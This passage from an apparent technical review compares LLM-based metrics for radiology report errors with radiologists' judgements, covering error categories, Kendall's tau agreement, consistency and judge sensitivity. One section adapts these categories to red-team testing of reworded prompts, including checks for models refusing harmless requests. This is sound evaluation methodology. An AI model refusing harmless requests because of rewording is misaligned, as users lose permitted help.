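- **Spurious comparison:** it adds that an earlier pneumothorax has resolved.
- **Omitted comparison:** it leaves out "larger than before".

Six radiologists counted clinically significant and insignificant errors separately in each category. They did not record why they considered an error significant, so, as *ReEvalMed* objects, developers can't learn the reasoning from the data. The radiologists also often disagreed about which errors were significant.

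*ReEvalMed* has a longer list of twelve aspects, drawn up with clinicians. Each aspect has a significant and an insignificant example. For location, severity, description and comparison, it also distinguishes omissions, fabrications and inaccuracies. The table gives shortened versions of the examples, with the reference before each arrow and the candidate after it. The last two columns give the closest match in the other schemes.

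| *ReEvalMed* aspect | Significant change | Insignificant change | ReXVal category | RadMatch attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Left rib fractures → right rib fractures | Left retrocardiac opacity → opacity behind the heart on the left | Location | Location, side |
| Severity | Mildly enlarged heart → severely enlarged | Severe enlargement → moderate to severe | Severity | Grade |
| Description | Irregular mass with spiky edges → round, smooth mass | Ill-defined opacities → poorly marginated opacities | None | Appearance |
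| Negation | No pneumothorax → pneumothorax | No effusion → no definite effusion | False finding | Status, certainty |
| Type of scan | See earlier CT → see earlier ultrasound | Consider CT → CT can be considered | None | None |
| Size and distance | 3 cm mass → 8 cm mass | Breathing tube 1 cm from the fork of the windpipe → 0.9 cm | None | Measurement |
| Comparison | Edema has improved → has worsened | No change in effusion → essentially unchanged | No exact match | Comparison |
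| Internal contradiction | Lungs clear → lungs clear, but consolidation on the right | No larger effusions → no larger effusions, but minimal ones may exist | None | None |
| Uncertainty | Pneumonia can't be confirmed or excluded → pneumonia | Possible infiltrate → likely infiltrate | None | Certainty |
| Terminology | Cavity suggesting tuberculosis → hole suggesting infection | 3 cm mass → 3 cm lesion | None | Diagnosis |
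| Noise | Irregular mass has grown → margins are "growing irregularly" | Misspelling of "atelectasis" | None | None |
| Style | More fluid on the left → more fluid on the right | Same findings in another order | Location | Side |

RadMatch's tenth attribute, extent, covers differences such as one nodule instead of several. CRIMSON has eight attributes for findings that appear in both reports, and they cover largely the same differences as RadMatch's. CRIMSON has separate attributes for saying too little about a diagnosis and for saying too much.

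### Size, uncertainty and contradiction

A radiologist using the ReXVal categories could file the 8 cm mass under severity, but the definitions don't mention size, so another might file it elsewhere or leave it out. Radiologists could also differ on how to file a change in uncertainty. For *Radiology Report Generation Models Evaluation Dataset For Chest X-rays (RadEvalX)*, Calamida, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues (2024) had two radiologists count errors in 100 AI-written reports. Their dataset keeps ReXVal's six categories and adds one for uncertainty that appears only in the candidate report and one for uncertainty that appears only in the reference.

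Internal contradictions are harder to fit into any scheme that compares a candidate with a reference. If the reference says the lungs are clear, a candidate that reports a consolidation has one false finding, whether or not it also says the lungs are clear. Yet a doctor who reads both statements in the same report can see that something is wrong, while a doctor who reads only about the consolidation has no warning. The lack of a category for contradictions probably mattered little in ReXVal, because its candidates were existing reports on other patients, chosen for their similarity to the reference, and human authors seldom contradict themselves within a few lines.

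Later schemes do name contradictions. *ReXErr-V1*, a dataset of chest X-ray reports with errors inserted by a language model, lists them among the typical errors of AI systems. Lu and colleagues put contradictions in a "critical" class above other significant errors because they undermine trust in the whole report. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (2026) makes them one of its main categories. It looked for errors within a single report, such as a description of a clear fracture line followed by a conclusion that there is no fracture.

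### Why the size of an edit is a poor guide

Changing "3 cm" to "8 cm" in a radiology report replaces one character but could change a patient's treatment. Changing "1 cm" to "0.9 cm" takes three character edits and shifts the reported position of a breathing tube by a millimetre. Rewriting "no interval change in pleural effusion" as "pleural effusion is essentially unchanged" alters most of the sentence without changing the finding. A judge that measures how much of the text changed would rate the first edit as the smallest error, although it is the most serious. *ReEvalMed* tested nine metrics, and all of them gave higher scores to reports with one short but serious error than to reports with longer, harmless changes.

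The same numerical difference can matter in one case and not in another. RadMatch's rules ignore the difference between an 11 mm and a 13 mm lung nodule, because two measurements of the same nodule can easily differ by 2 mm. But the rules treat the difference between 5 mm and 7 mm as major, because it crosses the 6 mm threshold above which doctors may order follow-up scans.

CRIMSON would classify the difference between 5 mm and 7 mm as negligible, because its threshold is a difference of more than 2 mm for nodules under 6 mm and more than 4 mm for larger ones. Both teams cite guidelines from the Fleischner Society, an association of chest imaging specialists, but they reach opposite conclusions about this example. One team considers whether the error is large compared with the nodule, and the other also considers whether it would change the next step in the patient's care. Two judges can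 therefore disagree even when both read the reports correctly.

### How serious is the finding?

The same kind of error can be trivial for one finding and dangerous for another. CRIMSON and RadMatch therefore rate the finding separately from the difference in how the reports describe it.

| Metric | Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | Urgent | Threatens life or needs immediate treatment | Tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air presses on the heart and lungs |
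| CRIMSON | Actionable, not urgent | Changes the patient's care | Moderate pleural effusion |
| CRIMSON | Not actionable | Has little effect but is worth recording | Extra rib at the base of the neck |
| CRIMSON | Expected or benign | Has no effect on care | Worn spine in an older patient |
| RadMatch | Critical | The doctor must know within minutes | Aortic dissection, a tear inside the wall of the body's main artery |
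| RadMatch | Urgent | Needs attention within hours or days | New suspicious mass |
| RadMatch | Notable | Needs follow-up, tests or treatment | 7 mm polyp in the gallbladder |
| RadMatch | Routine | Needs none of these | 4 mm lung nodule on a CT scan |

Baharoon and colleagues separated CRIMSON's two lowest levels because radiologists differ widely in how many harmless findings they mention. Corbière and colleagues adapted RadMatch's levels from the American College of Radiology's categories for how quickly a finding requires action.

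The two scales don't match exactly. CRIMSON classes a correctly placed tube as "not actionable", so the penalty for omitting it is small. RadMatch classes it as "notable" if the report comments on its position, so omitting it counts as a full significant error.

CRIMSON's ratings also depend on the patient's age for findings such as calcium in the aorta, so the same pair of reports can get different scores for patients of different ages. A judge given only the reports can't account for age unless the reports state it.

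### The clinical question decides

The reason for the scan can matter even more than the patient's age. Suppose the reference contains the sentence "No pulmonary embolism", and the candidate leaves it out but is otherwise identical. If the doctor suspected an embolism, RadMatch treats the sentence as critical and the omission as a significant error. If the scan was part of a general check-up, RadMatch treats the same sentence as routine and doesn't count the omission as an error.

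This rule applies mainly to statements that something is absent. An acute, life-threatening condition is critical whatever the reason for the scan, because the patient needs treatment even if nobody was looking for the condition.

The reason for the scan can also change how much a hedging word matters. *ReEvalMed* lists "no definite pleural effusion" as a harmless variation on "no pleural effusion". RadMatch usually treats such a hedge as a minor difference too. But if the doctor suspects an embolism and the reference report rules it out, "no definite pulmonary embolism" counts as an error, because the doctor may need another test.

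The instructions for GREEN's model contain the two reports and the error categories, but no separate statement of why the doctor ordered the scan. Unless one of the reports mentions the reason, the model lacks the information to judge whether the omission matters. CRIMSON misses the omission either way, because it ignores normal findings.

### An illustration for red-team prompts

Other tasks need other categories. *MedVAL-Bench*, which covers several kinds of medical text, includes one for misleading justifications, because some of those texts contain reasoning. An input check in red-teaming compares requests, which tell a model to do something. The following scheme is an untested illustration derived from the radiology schemes, applied to an everyday request:

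"Write a note asking my neighbour to water the three ferns on the balcony if it doesn't rain, but not the cactus. I'll probably be back on Sunday."

| Category | Original | Changes the meaning | Keeps the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | my neighbour | my sister | the person next door |
| Action | water | repot | give some water to |
| Quantity | three ferns | two ferns | 3 ferns |
| Negation | but not the cactus | and also the cactus | but leave the cactus dry |
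| Condition | if it doesn't rain | even if it rains | unless it rains |
| Certainty | probably back | definitely back | likely to be back |
| Scope | on the balcony | anywhere in the flat | out on the balcony |

Quantity corresponds roughly to measurement in RadMatch, negation to status, certainty to certainty, and scope to extent. Actor, action and condition are additions, because a radiology report describes one patient's scan, while a request can involve several people and depend on future events.

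A tester could replace the request with: "Could you draft a message to the person next door? The 3 balcony ferns need watering unless it rains, and the cactus should stay dry. I'm likely to be back on Sunday." Most of the wording is new, but no category has changed. In contrast, replacing only "but not" with "and also" in the original request reverses the instruction about the cactus.

In red-teaming, the behaviour under test takes the place of the clinical question. If testers want to know whether rewording a request makes a model get details wrong, changing "three ferns" to "two ferns" is significant, because a correct note has to give the new number. If they want to know whether rewording makes the model refuse harmless requests, the same change is insignificant, because the model should write the note in both cases. The testers therefore have to tell the judge which behaviour they are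 testing, and they have to decide this before they see the model's answers. Otherwise they could accept or reject a rewording according to whether it produced a failure.

Sharma and colleagues require both questions to have the same correct answer. This criterion works well for questions with one short answer. For open-ended requests, testers also have to say which features of an answer make it correct.

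### Can fixed categories cover unforeseen errors?

A fixed list will miss some changes. If a rewording added "My neighbour is eight years old", none of the seven elements in the table would change, but a good note would need simpler language and might suggest asking an adult for help. A judge that checked only those elements would approve the rewording. If the model then adapted its note for a child, the difference would look like a failure.

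Judges may also put an unforeseen error in the wrong category. Ostmeier and colleagues show a sample summary of GREEN's results that gives an invented discussion between doctors as an example of a spurious comparison. The discussion was missing from the reference, but it isn't a comparison with an earlier scan. Anyone who used the category counts to improve the report-writing model would look for the wrong problem.

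Even an error that fits the list can fall under more than one aspect. Lu and colleagues instruct the judge to assign every error to exactly one of *ReEvalMed*'s twelve aspects. But in *ReEvalMed*'s example of a significant change in style, the larger effusion moves from the left to the right, which is also an error of location. Two judges could therefore find the same error and report different totals for each aspect.

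The judge could instead describe each error in its own words. This could capture the neighbour's age, and a program could still count the descriptions. But counting the errors that involve negation would require first sorting the descriptions into kinds, which would bring the categories back. GREEN's summary does some of this sorting automatically. Within each category, a program groups descriptions with similar embeddings and prints typical examples from the largest group. But descriptions with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings, so "on the left, not the right" and "on the right, not the left" may end up in the same group.

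Free descriptions are also harder to audit. If a judge has to give a verdict on negation for every pair, an auditor can search the pairs marked "no change" for missed negations. When a free description doesn't mention negation, the auditor can't tell whether the judge checked for it.

A scheme can combine fixed categories with a way to handle exceptions. RadMatch lists many findings for each level of urgency, but the model rates an unlisted abnormality by the levels' general definitions. The "other errors" category in the quality assurance study shows a risk of this approach, because it groups numbering mistakes with confusion between centimetres and millimetres, which makes a measurement wrong by a factor of ten. Each entry in an "other" category therefore needs a description and its own rating of seriousness. If the same kind of error keeps appearing there, the testers can give it its own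 category and apply that category to the pairs they have already judged.

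## How closely do the metrics agree with radiologists?

Which errors are important is partly a matter of opinion, so researchers test metrics against the judgements of several radiologists. In four public benchmarks, radiologists compared candidate reports with reference reports and recorded the errors. A metric scores the same candidates, and Kendall's tau measures how closely its ranking matches the radiologists'. All the figures below are arranged so that a higher tau means closer agreement.

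### The four benchmarks

| Benchmark | Candidates | Source of the candidates | Radiologists | What they recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | 200, four for each of 50 chest X-rays | Reports on other patients | Six | Significant and insignificant errors |
| RadEvalExpert | 624, three for each of 208 chest X-ray studies | Three report-writing models | Board-certified radiologists | Significant and insignificant errors |
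| RadPref | 200, two for each of 100 chest X-rays | A report-writing model and a GPT model | Three chest specialists | Quality from 1 to 5, and errors with their severity |
| MetricEval-BodyCT | 300, three for each of 100 CT scans of the chest or abdomen | Copies of the reference with added errors | Two of a group of four for each candidate | Errors with their type and significance, and a ranking of the three candidates |

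Yu and colleagues chose the candidate reports for ReXVal by searching a large collection of existing reports for the ones that scored highest against each reference on BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert similarity and RadGraph. They warn that the dataset may therefore not represent AI-written reports that differ a lot from the reference. The six radiologists were co-investigators in the study but did not know where each candidate came from.

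RadEvalExpert, by Xu and colleagues, uses reports that AI models wrote from the images. Radiologists found an average of 3.94 significant errors per candidate report, compared with 1.17 in ReXVal.

Baharoon and colleagues describe several ways of making RadPref's candidate reports, including picking reports at random and having a language model edit the reference. But Corbière and colleagues found that every pair in the released data consists of one report by MedGemma and one by a GPT model.

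Corbière and colleagues built MetricEval-BodyCT because the other three benchmarks cover only chest X-rays. They had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite each reference three times and insert up to seven errors per copy. The three copies have the same style and similar lengths, so a metric can't rank them by style. The radiologists did not know which errors the model had inserted, and the benchmark uses their error counts, not the number inserted.

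### Agreement on each benchmark

The table shows Kendall's tau with the radiologists' counts of total errors or of significant errors only.

| Metric | ReXVal, total | RadPref, total | Body CT, total | RadEvalExpert, significant | RadPref, significant | Body CT, significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
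| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| RadFact | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| BLEU | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Number of words in the candidate | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.24 | – | – |

GREEN's agreement with radiologists on total errors falls from 0.63 on ReXVal to 0.16 on body CT, and RadMatch's falls from 0.79 to 0.53. On significant errors in body CT, RadMatch's agreement is 0.45. The radiologists also agree less with one another about body CT, so the reports are probably harder to judge. But their agreement on total errors falls only from 0.81 to 0.69, a much smaller drop than GREEN's.

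Another likely cause of RadCliQ's fall from 0.61 to 0.11 is that it was trained on part of ReXVal. On RadEvalExpert, Xu and colleagues found that CheXbert's scores rose slightly with the number of significant errors, which means it tended to rank reports in the wrong direction. None of the metrics they tested tracked the number of insignificant errors.

Agreement also varies widely between types of error, which a report's total hides. In body CT, 57% of the errors that radiologists recorded were invented findings. RadMatch's error count agreed with the radiologists' count of these at 0.63, compared with 0.82 between radiologists. For each of the other seven types, including omissions and wrong measurements, no metric's agreement with radiologists exceeded 0.22, although radiologists agreed with each other on wrong measurements at 0.82. These comparisons use each metric's overall score, which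 isn't designed to count a single type of error, and some types are rare. Still, a metric with a respectable overall tau may barely reflect wrong measurements.

Corbière and colleagues developed RadMatch, built the body CT benchmark and computed most of the figures in the table. RadMatch has the highest value of any metric in every column, so a test by another group would be especially useful.

### How closely do radiologists agree with one another?

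Researchers usually compare a metric's tau with the agreement between human experts. Corbière and colleagues report that RadMatch reaches this level on significant errors in body CT, where its tau is 0.45, compared with 0.40 between radiologists. But 0.40 is a low standard. If there were no ties, two radiologists with a tau of 0.40 would put 70% of report pairs in the same order. RadMatch's 0.45 would correspond to about 73%, and guessing would give 50%.

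The radiologists mostly disagreed about which errors were significant, and agreed much better on how many errors there were. They recorded 1,582 errors and rated only 29% of them significant, although Corbière and colleagues had intended every inserted error to be significant. They rated 71% of the invented findings insignificant, probably because many were harmless conditions. They recorded only three errors, none of them significant, in 32 readings of the 16 candidates without inserted errors, so they were not marking errors at random. Significant errors averaged only 0.77 per reading, so a different opinion about a single error could change a report's rank.

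On RadPref, RadMatch fell short of the radiologists in the same comparison. The three radiologists agreed with one another on significant errors at 0.77, and RadMatch reached 0.63. They rated findings on a scale of defined severity levels, which may have helped them agree, and all three specialized in chest radiology. RadMatch therefore matched radiologists only on the other benchmark, where radiologists agreed poorly about which errors were significant.

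A metric can agree with radiologists more closely than they agree with each other, although Ostmeier and colleagues treat agreement between experts as an upper limit. Suppose each radiologist's count combines a judgement that all radiologists share with independent personal error. For an ordinary linear correlation, the agreement between two radiologists is then the product of their agreements with the shared judgement. If two equally reliable radiologists correlate at 0.40, each correlates with the shared judgement at about 0.63 (the square root of 0.40). A metric that captured the shared judgement perfectly would therefore also correlate with each radiologist at about 0.63. Kendall's tau doesn't follow this formula exactly, but the reasoning is the same, so a metric can exceed the experts' agreement and still be far from perfect.

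Ostmeier and colleagues give more than one figure for human agreement on ReXVal. Their main table gives 0.81 for total errors, but their text also gives ranges of 0.41 to 0.60 and 0.48 to 0.64, citing a chart of more detailed error counts. They describe GREEN's 0.63 as competitive by comparing it with the second range. However, GREEN was tested on total errors, and its 0.63 is well below the expert agreement of 0.81 on that measure.

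On ReXVal, two radiologists' counts of significant errors in the same report differed by 0.83 on average, which is large when the average report has only 1.17. If reports were allowed at most one significant error, the same report would often pass with one radiologist and fail with another.

Baharoon and colleagues compared CRIMSON's severity ratings of individual errors with those of three radiologists. The ratings matched in 75–82% of cases, depending on the radiologist, and most disagreements were between neighbouring levels. But the comparison includes only errors that both CRIMSON and the radiologist had detected, so it doesn't measure how often CRIMSON misses a serious error.

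### How much can a word count achieve?

Corbière and colleagues also tested the number of words in the candidate report as a baseline that ignores meaning. On ReXVal, its tau with the total number of errors was 0.59, higher than RadFact's 0.57 and close to GREEN's 0.63. On RadEvalExpert, its tau was 0.24, about the same as CRIMSON's and RadFact's.

Longer reports probably contain more errors because they make more statements, each of which can be wrong. A tau of about 0.6 on ReXVal is weak evidence that a metric assesses the reports' meaning, because a program could get that score by counting words. This doesn't prove that GREEN or RadFact merely measures length. On body CT, where the candidate reports for each scan have similar lengths, word count's tau was only 0.02, so RadMatch's 0.53 there is better evidence than its 0.79 on ReXVal.

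The usual way of calculating tau adds to the problem because it pools all the candidates, comparing reports on different patients as well as reports on the same patient. RadEvalExpert's 624 candidates form 194,376 pairs, but only 624 of these, or 0.3%, consist of two reports on the same study. The rest pair reports on different studies, such as one on a healthy patient and one on a patient with six abnormalities. The second report will usually have more errors because there is more to get wrong. A metric can therefore rank such a pair correctly by giving the harder case a worse score, even if it detects none of the errors.

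When Corbière and colleagues compared only candidate reports for the same study, RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON on significant errors shrank from 0.27 to 0.10. The smaller lead had a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.20, so it may be negligible. Comparisons within a study are relevant for judging which of two models wrote the better report on the same X-ray. The red-teaming equivalent is to compare rewordings of the same question, instead of mixing rewordings of easy and hard questions.

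### Error counts and overall ratings

A metric's tau also depends on whether the metric produces the same kind of number as the radiologists do. Because GREEN's score is a ratio, a report with ten matched findings and one significant error gets 0.91, the same as a report with 30 matched findings and three significant errors. Radiologists who count errors would rank the first report above the second, so GREEN's agreement with them falls even if it finds every error.

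Ostmeier and colleagues tested this by adding up the errors that GREEN's model listed instead of computing the ratio. GREEN's tau with the radiologists' total on ReXVal rose from 0.63 to 0.79, the same as RadMatch's, so RadMatch's apparent advantage on this benchmark could come entirely from comparing a count with a ratio. Baharoon and colleagues found a similar pattern for CRIMSON when they split ReXVal into four groups by the metric used to select each candidate. Across the groups, agreement with the number of significant errors was 0.61–0.71 for CRIMSON's normal score, 0.77–0.80 for a sum of its errors weighted by severity, and 0.73–0.77 for RadMatch's count of significant errors.

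Counting has less of an advantage when radiologists give an overall rating instead. On RadPref, Corbière and colleagues compared the difference between two candidate reports' scores with the difference between their ratings from radiologists. RadMatch and CRIMSON both reached a tau of 0.64. RadMatch gave the two candidates the same count in 26 of the 100 cases, so it couldn't rank them. Ostmeier and colleagues also asked two radiologists which of two reports they preferred. GREEN's ratio predicted the preference in 62% of cases and its error count did so in 57%, but the sample was too small to show that either method was better.

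The clearest evidence comes from *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities and Anatomies* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026), which tested several metrics on both kinds of judgement. The error counts came from the part of RadEvalExpert that covers the detailed findings of chest X-rays. The ratings came from 444 report pairs that experts had scored from 0 to 5, taken from RaTE-Eval, a dataset that spans nine types of imaging and 22 parts of the body. The paper ran the metrics' prompts on three general language models: GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

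They also proposed their own metric, VERT. It prompts the language model for the same list of errors as GREEN, but also has the model score the report's overall accuracy instead of calculating the score with a formula. The table gives the range of tau across the three models.

| Metric | RadEvalExpert, error counts | RaTE-Eval, overall ratings |
|---|---|---|
| VERT | 0.33–0.37 | 0.43–0.45 |
| GREEN's ratio | 0.29–0.33 | 0.34–0.43 |
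| GREEN's error count | 0.51–0.56 | 0.19–0.25 |
| CRIMSON | 0.20–0.26 | 0.22–0.30 |
| FineRadScore | 0.17–0.38 | 0.14–0.21 |

GREEN's error count predicted error counts better than any other method in the table, but it was one of the worst at predicting ratings. VERT beat GREEN's ratio with all three models on both datasets, but it was far behind GREEN's error count on RadEvalExpert. Testers who want to know how many errors a report contains should therefore use a count and check it against expert counts, while those who want a general impression of quality can ask the model for it directly.

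CRIMSON's low agreement with radiologists is harder to explain. Its guidelines cover only chest X-rays, which may explain the result on RaTE-Eval but not the one on RadEvalExpert, which consists of chest X-rays. The choice of language model isn't the reason either, because Corbière and colleagues ran CRIMSON with GPT-5.2, as its developers intended, and got only 0.23 on the full benchmark. Part of the explanation may be that CRIMSON also produces a normalized score, which is being compared with a count.

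Training a judge on one dataset greatly improved its results there, but not on another dataset. When Bologna and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-30B, on RaTE-Eval ratings, it scored 0.58 on new pairs from that dataset, higher than any other judge they tried, but only 0.19 on RadEvalExpert. Letting the language models reason longer did not reliably help either. With GREEN's prompt, Claude Opus fell from 0.45 at low reasoning effort to 0.20 at high effort.

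### Why did GREEN do well in another study of CT reports?

GREEN's 0.16 on body CT seems to contradict *CTEST-METRIC* (Sharma, Bejar and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight metrics on chest CT reports. In that study, GREEN agreed best with the experts, with a correlation of 0.70. RadGraph-F1 reached 0.53, and the measures based on wording were between 0.26 and 0.35.

Part of the gap comes from using different correlation measures. The 0.70 is a Spearman correlation, which compares the reports' positions in two rankings and usually gives higher values than Kendall's tau for the same data. Bologna and colleagues note that a Spearman correlation of 0.7 can correspond to a tau of about 0.5. The remaining gap is between about 0.5 and 0.16.

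The part of the body scanned doesn't explain the rest of the difference. GREEN's tau on the chest scans in MetricEval-BodyCT was 0.15, no better than on the abdomen. Automated judges can also assess CT reports, since VERT's agreement with ratings in RaTE-Eval was higher for CT (0.56) than for X-rays (0.53) or MRI (0.46), although each figure is based on fewer than 90 pairs.

The two studies also chose their reports very differently. Sharma, Bejar and colleagues had seven AI models write reports and, for each model, picked the 25 on which the eight metrics disagreed most, for a total of 175. This is a sensible way to find out which metric to believe when they conflict, but the sample isn't typical, because each report was included on the basis of an unusually high or low score from some metric. If GREEN was often that metric, its scores in the sample would be more spread out than usual, which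 tends to raise a correlation.

The reports in MetricEval-BodyCT, in contrast, are edited copies of the reference and closely resemble one another. By RadMatch's count, they convey 90% of the critical and urgent findings in the references, while the AI-written reports in RadEvalExpert convey 20%. It is harder to distinguish a copy with three errors from one with five than a mostly correct report from a mostly wrong one. In a long CT report, the number of findings that GREEN matches may also vary enough to hide the effect of a few errors on the ratio.

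Another difference is that the experts in *CTEST-METRIC* gave overall ratings, which suit GREEN's ratio better than error counts do. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists for MetricEval-BodyCT also ranked each scan's three candidates by faithfulness to the reference, and GREEN's agreement with that ranking was only 0.14. The choice of reports is therefore the most likely cause. GREEN may be able to identify bad CT reports among very different ones, but there is little evidence that it can detect a few errors in an otherwise correct report.

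Ostmeier and colleagues had already seen signs of this weakness in 2024. On 15 pairs of abdominal CT reports with about nine significant errors each, GREEN's error count was off by 5.3 on average. Extra training on other types of scan reduced this to 3.1.

### Good rankings can hide wrong counts

A metric can rank reports well and still get the number of errors wrong. The table compares the average number of errors radiologists found per report with RadMatch's count of significant errors. The last column gives the count from the same language model, Gemma 4 31B, when Corbière and colleagues asked it for this number in a single prompt.

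| Benchmark | Radiologists, total | Radiologists, significant | RadMatch, significant | Single prompt, significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | 1.64 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.69 |
| RadPref | 2.64 | 1.36 | 1.40 | 2.29 |
| Body CT | 2.64 | 0.77 | 1.15 | 2.40 |
| RadEvalExpert | 4.67 | 3.94 | 2.18 | 3.43 |

RadMatch's average error counts are close to the radiologists' on ReXVal and RadPref. On body CT it counts about 50% more significant errors than the radiologists do, and on RadEvalExpert it misses nearly half of the significant errors they count. Suppose a hospital accepted a report-writing system only if it made fewer than three significant errors per report. The systems in RadEvalExpert would pass by RadMatch's count but fail by the radiologists', even though RadMatch ranks their reports better than the other metrics in the first table do.

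Multiplying RadMatch's count by a fixed factor wouldn't solve this, because the count is too high on one benchmark and too low on another. Bologna and colleagues found a similar pattern within RadEvalExpert. Most of the language models they tested overcounted errors in reports with fewer than six and undercounted them in reports with more. Such a judge understates the difference between the best and worst systems.

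RadMatch's error count also depends on the language model it uses. Strong models gave fairly similar counts on ReXVal, from 1.40 to 1.62 errors per report, but a weak model can be much less accurate. MedGemma 1.5 4B counted almost 11 errors per body CT report, while the better models counted two or three, mainly because it often failed to match the findings correctly. Its tau for significant errors on those reports was 0.17, so in this case the problem also showed up in the rank correlation.

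The single prompt's tau was slightly higher than RadMatch's on ReXVal (0.81 against 0.79) and RadEvalExpert (0.56 against 0.52), and clearly higher for total errors in body CT (0.66 against 0.53). However, the model doesn't seem to follow the prompt's instruction to count only significant errors. On body CT it counted 2.40 errors per report, close to the radiologists' total of 2.64 and about three times their number of significant errors. Its count also correlated as closely with the insignificant errors (0.46) as with the significant ones (0.42). RadMatch's count had a correlation of 0.45 with the significant errors and 0.17 with the insignificant ones, so its three stages help separate the two.

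### Do the scores stay the same when someone repeats the test?

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so Corbière and colleagues scored the same reports four times. RadMatch gave the same error count every time for 99.5% of the candidate reports in ReXVal and RadEvalExpert, but for only 76% in body CT. The largest change for a single CT report was four errors. The average over the whole benchmark varied much less, with a standard deviation of at most 0.03 errors per report.

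CRIMSON gave the same score in all five runs for 62% of the candidates in ReXVal, 50% in RadEvalExpert and 19% in body CT. This comparison somewhat understates CRIMSON's consistency, because a score with decimals changes more easily than a whole number. The standard deviation of its scores for the same report averaged only 0.04–0.06. But in each benchmark, at least one report's score changed by at least one point on a scale from −1 to 1. As with ICARE, such changes matter more for a single report than for an average.

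Changing the computer hardware or the number of reports processed at once altered RadMatch's count for 7% of the candidates in ReXVal and 26% in body CT, but changed its agreement with radiologists by at most 0.017. GREEN repeats its scores exactly because its model always outputs the most probable next word. Yet its tau on body CT is only 0.16, so a metric can be perfectly reliable and still have little validity.

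### Radiologists' review of RadMatch's decisions

Tau can't show whether a metric found the right errors or only the right number of them. To test this, Corbière and colleagues had three radiologists review 1,091 of RadMatch's decisions on 60 pairs of reports. AI models wrote most of the candidate reports, and 48 of the pairs were CT reports. The radiologists confirmed 98.5% of the decisions about which findings matched, and agreed that 93.6% of the errors RadMatch counted were errors of some kind.

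The radiologists were less satisfied with RadMatch's ratings of significance. Of the 100 errors it rated significant, they disagreed with 25, judging 21 to be insignificant and four not to be errors at all. They also raised ten errors from insignificant to significant and added three significant errors that RadMatch had not recorded. RadMatch's precision for significant errors was therefore 75%, and its true positive rate was 75 out of 88, or 85%. It did worst on abdominal CT, where the radiologists confirmed 43 of the 61 errors it rated significant.

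These figures probably overstate how closely RadMatch agrees with radiologists, because the radiologists saw its verdicts before giving their own. People tend to accept a plausible suggestion, especially when checking it means searching two long reports again. The effect is likely to be greatest for errors that RadMatch missed, since a list of its decisions draws attention to what it found. Only one radiologist reviewed each pair, so it is also unknown how often another would have made the same corrections.

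RadMatch's count for each pair agreed with the radiologist's corrected count at a tau of 0.71, compared with 0.45 for significant errors in MetricEval-BodyCT, where the radiologists counted without help. The two figures come from different sets of reports, and the radiologist behind the 0.71 started from RadMatch's counts. The 0.45 is therefore the better guide to whether a radiologist working alone would reach the same result, since the 0.71 measures how much of RadMatch's work a radiologist would change.

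## Do judges catch small changes of meaning and ignore harmless rewording?

Many safety tests need a yes-or-no verdict on each pair of texts, not a ranking. A judge can then make two kinds of mistake: it can miss a change of meaning, or it can object to harmless rewording. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measure the two separately:

*invariance S = harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged ÷ all harmless edits*

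*change detection R = meaning-changing edits that change the verdict ÷ all meaning-changing edits*

A judge that calls every text acceptable never changes its verdict, so its S is 1 and its R is 0. A judge that changes its verdict after any edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Both are useless, but each has an average of 0.5, and a weighted average would favour one of them. The harmonic mean would give both a zero, but it would give the same score to a judge with an S of 0.9 and an R of 0.5 as to a judge with an S of 0.5 and an R of 0.9. In an input check, the first accepts half of the questions whose meaning changed, which creates false failures, while the second rejects half of the fair rewordings, which hides real failures.

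Chen and colleagues prove that every combination of S and R is possible, so a high S gives no information about R. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, had already tested both sensitivity to changes of meaning and invariance to harmless rewording, although Chen and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, earlier studies of judges had measured only invariance. Ramprasad and Wallace used summaries that contained factual mistakes, versions that people had corrected with as few changes as possible, and harmless rewordings produced by GPT-4. For some of the six metrics, scores changed more after harmless edits than after corrections. The metric that prompted a language model, GPT-4o-mini, was the best at distinguishing corrections from harmless edits.

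If a judge gives a score, testers can raise its R by choosing a cut-off that flags more texts, but this usually lowers its S. Comparing two judges on R alone is therefore misleading unless their S is about the same.

### Radiology judges flag too many harmless changes

*ReEvalMed* includes a test with 400 pairs of chest X-ray reports. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, rewrote real reports, and clinicians checked the rewrites. Half of the pairs contain a clinically significant error, and the other half contain only harmless changes.

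Lu and colleagues gave these pairs to eight language models. Each model saw both reports and sorted the differences into critical, significant and insignificant. A pair was flagged if the model found at least one critical or significant difference. Here, R is the true positive rate, and S, which measures invariance, is roughly 1 minus the false positive rate. Lu and colleagues use R for invariance instead, and call it "robustness". The table also shows a two-pass version of the test.

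| Judge | Errors caught, one pass | Harmless pairs accepted, one pass | Errors caught, two passes | Harmless pairs accepted, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% | 98.0% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% | 95.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% | 57.5% | 65.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 97.0% | 53.5% | 96.5% | 45.0% |
| LingShu-32B (medical) | 99.5% | 64.0% | 97.5% | 5.5% |
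| Hulu-Med-32B (medical) | 100.0% | 23.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
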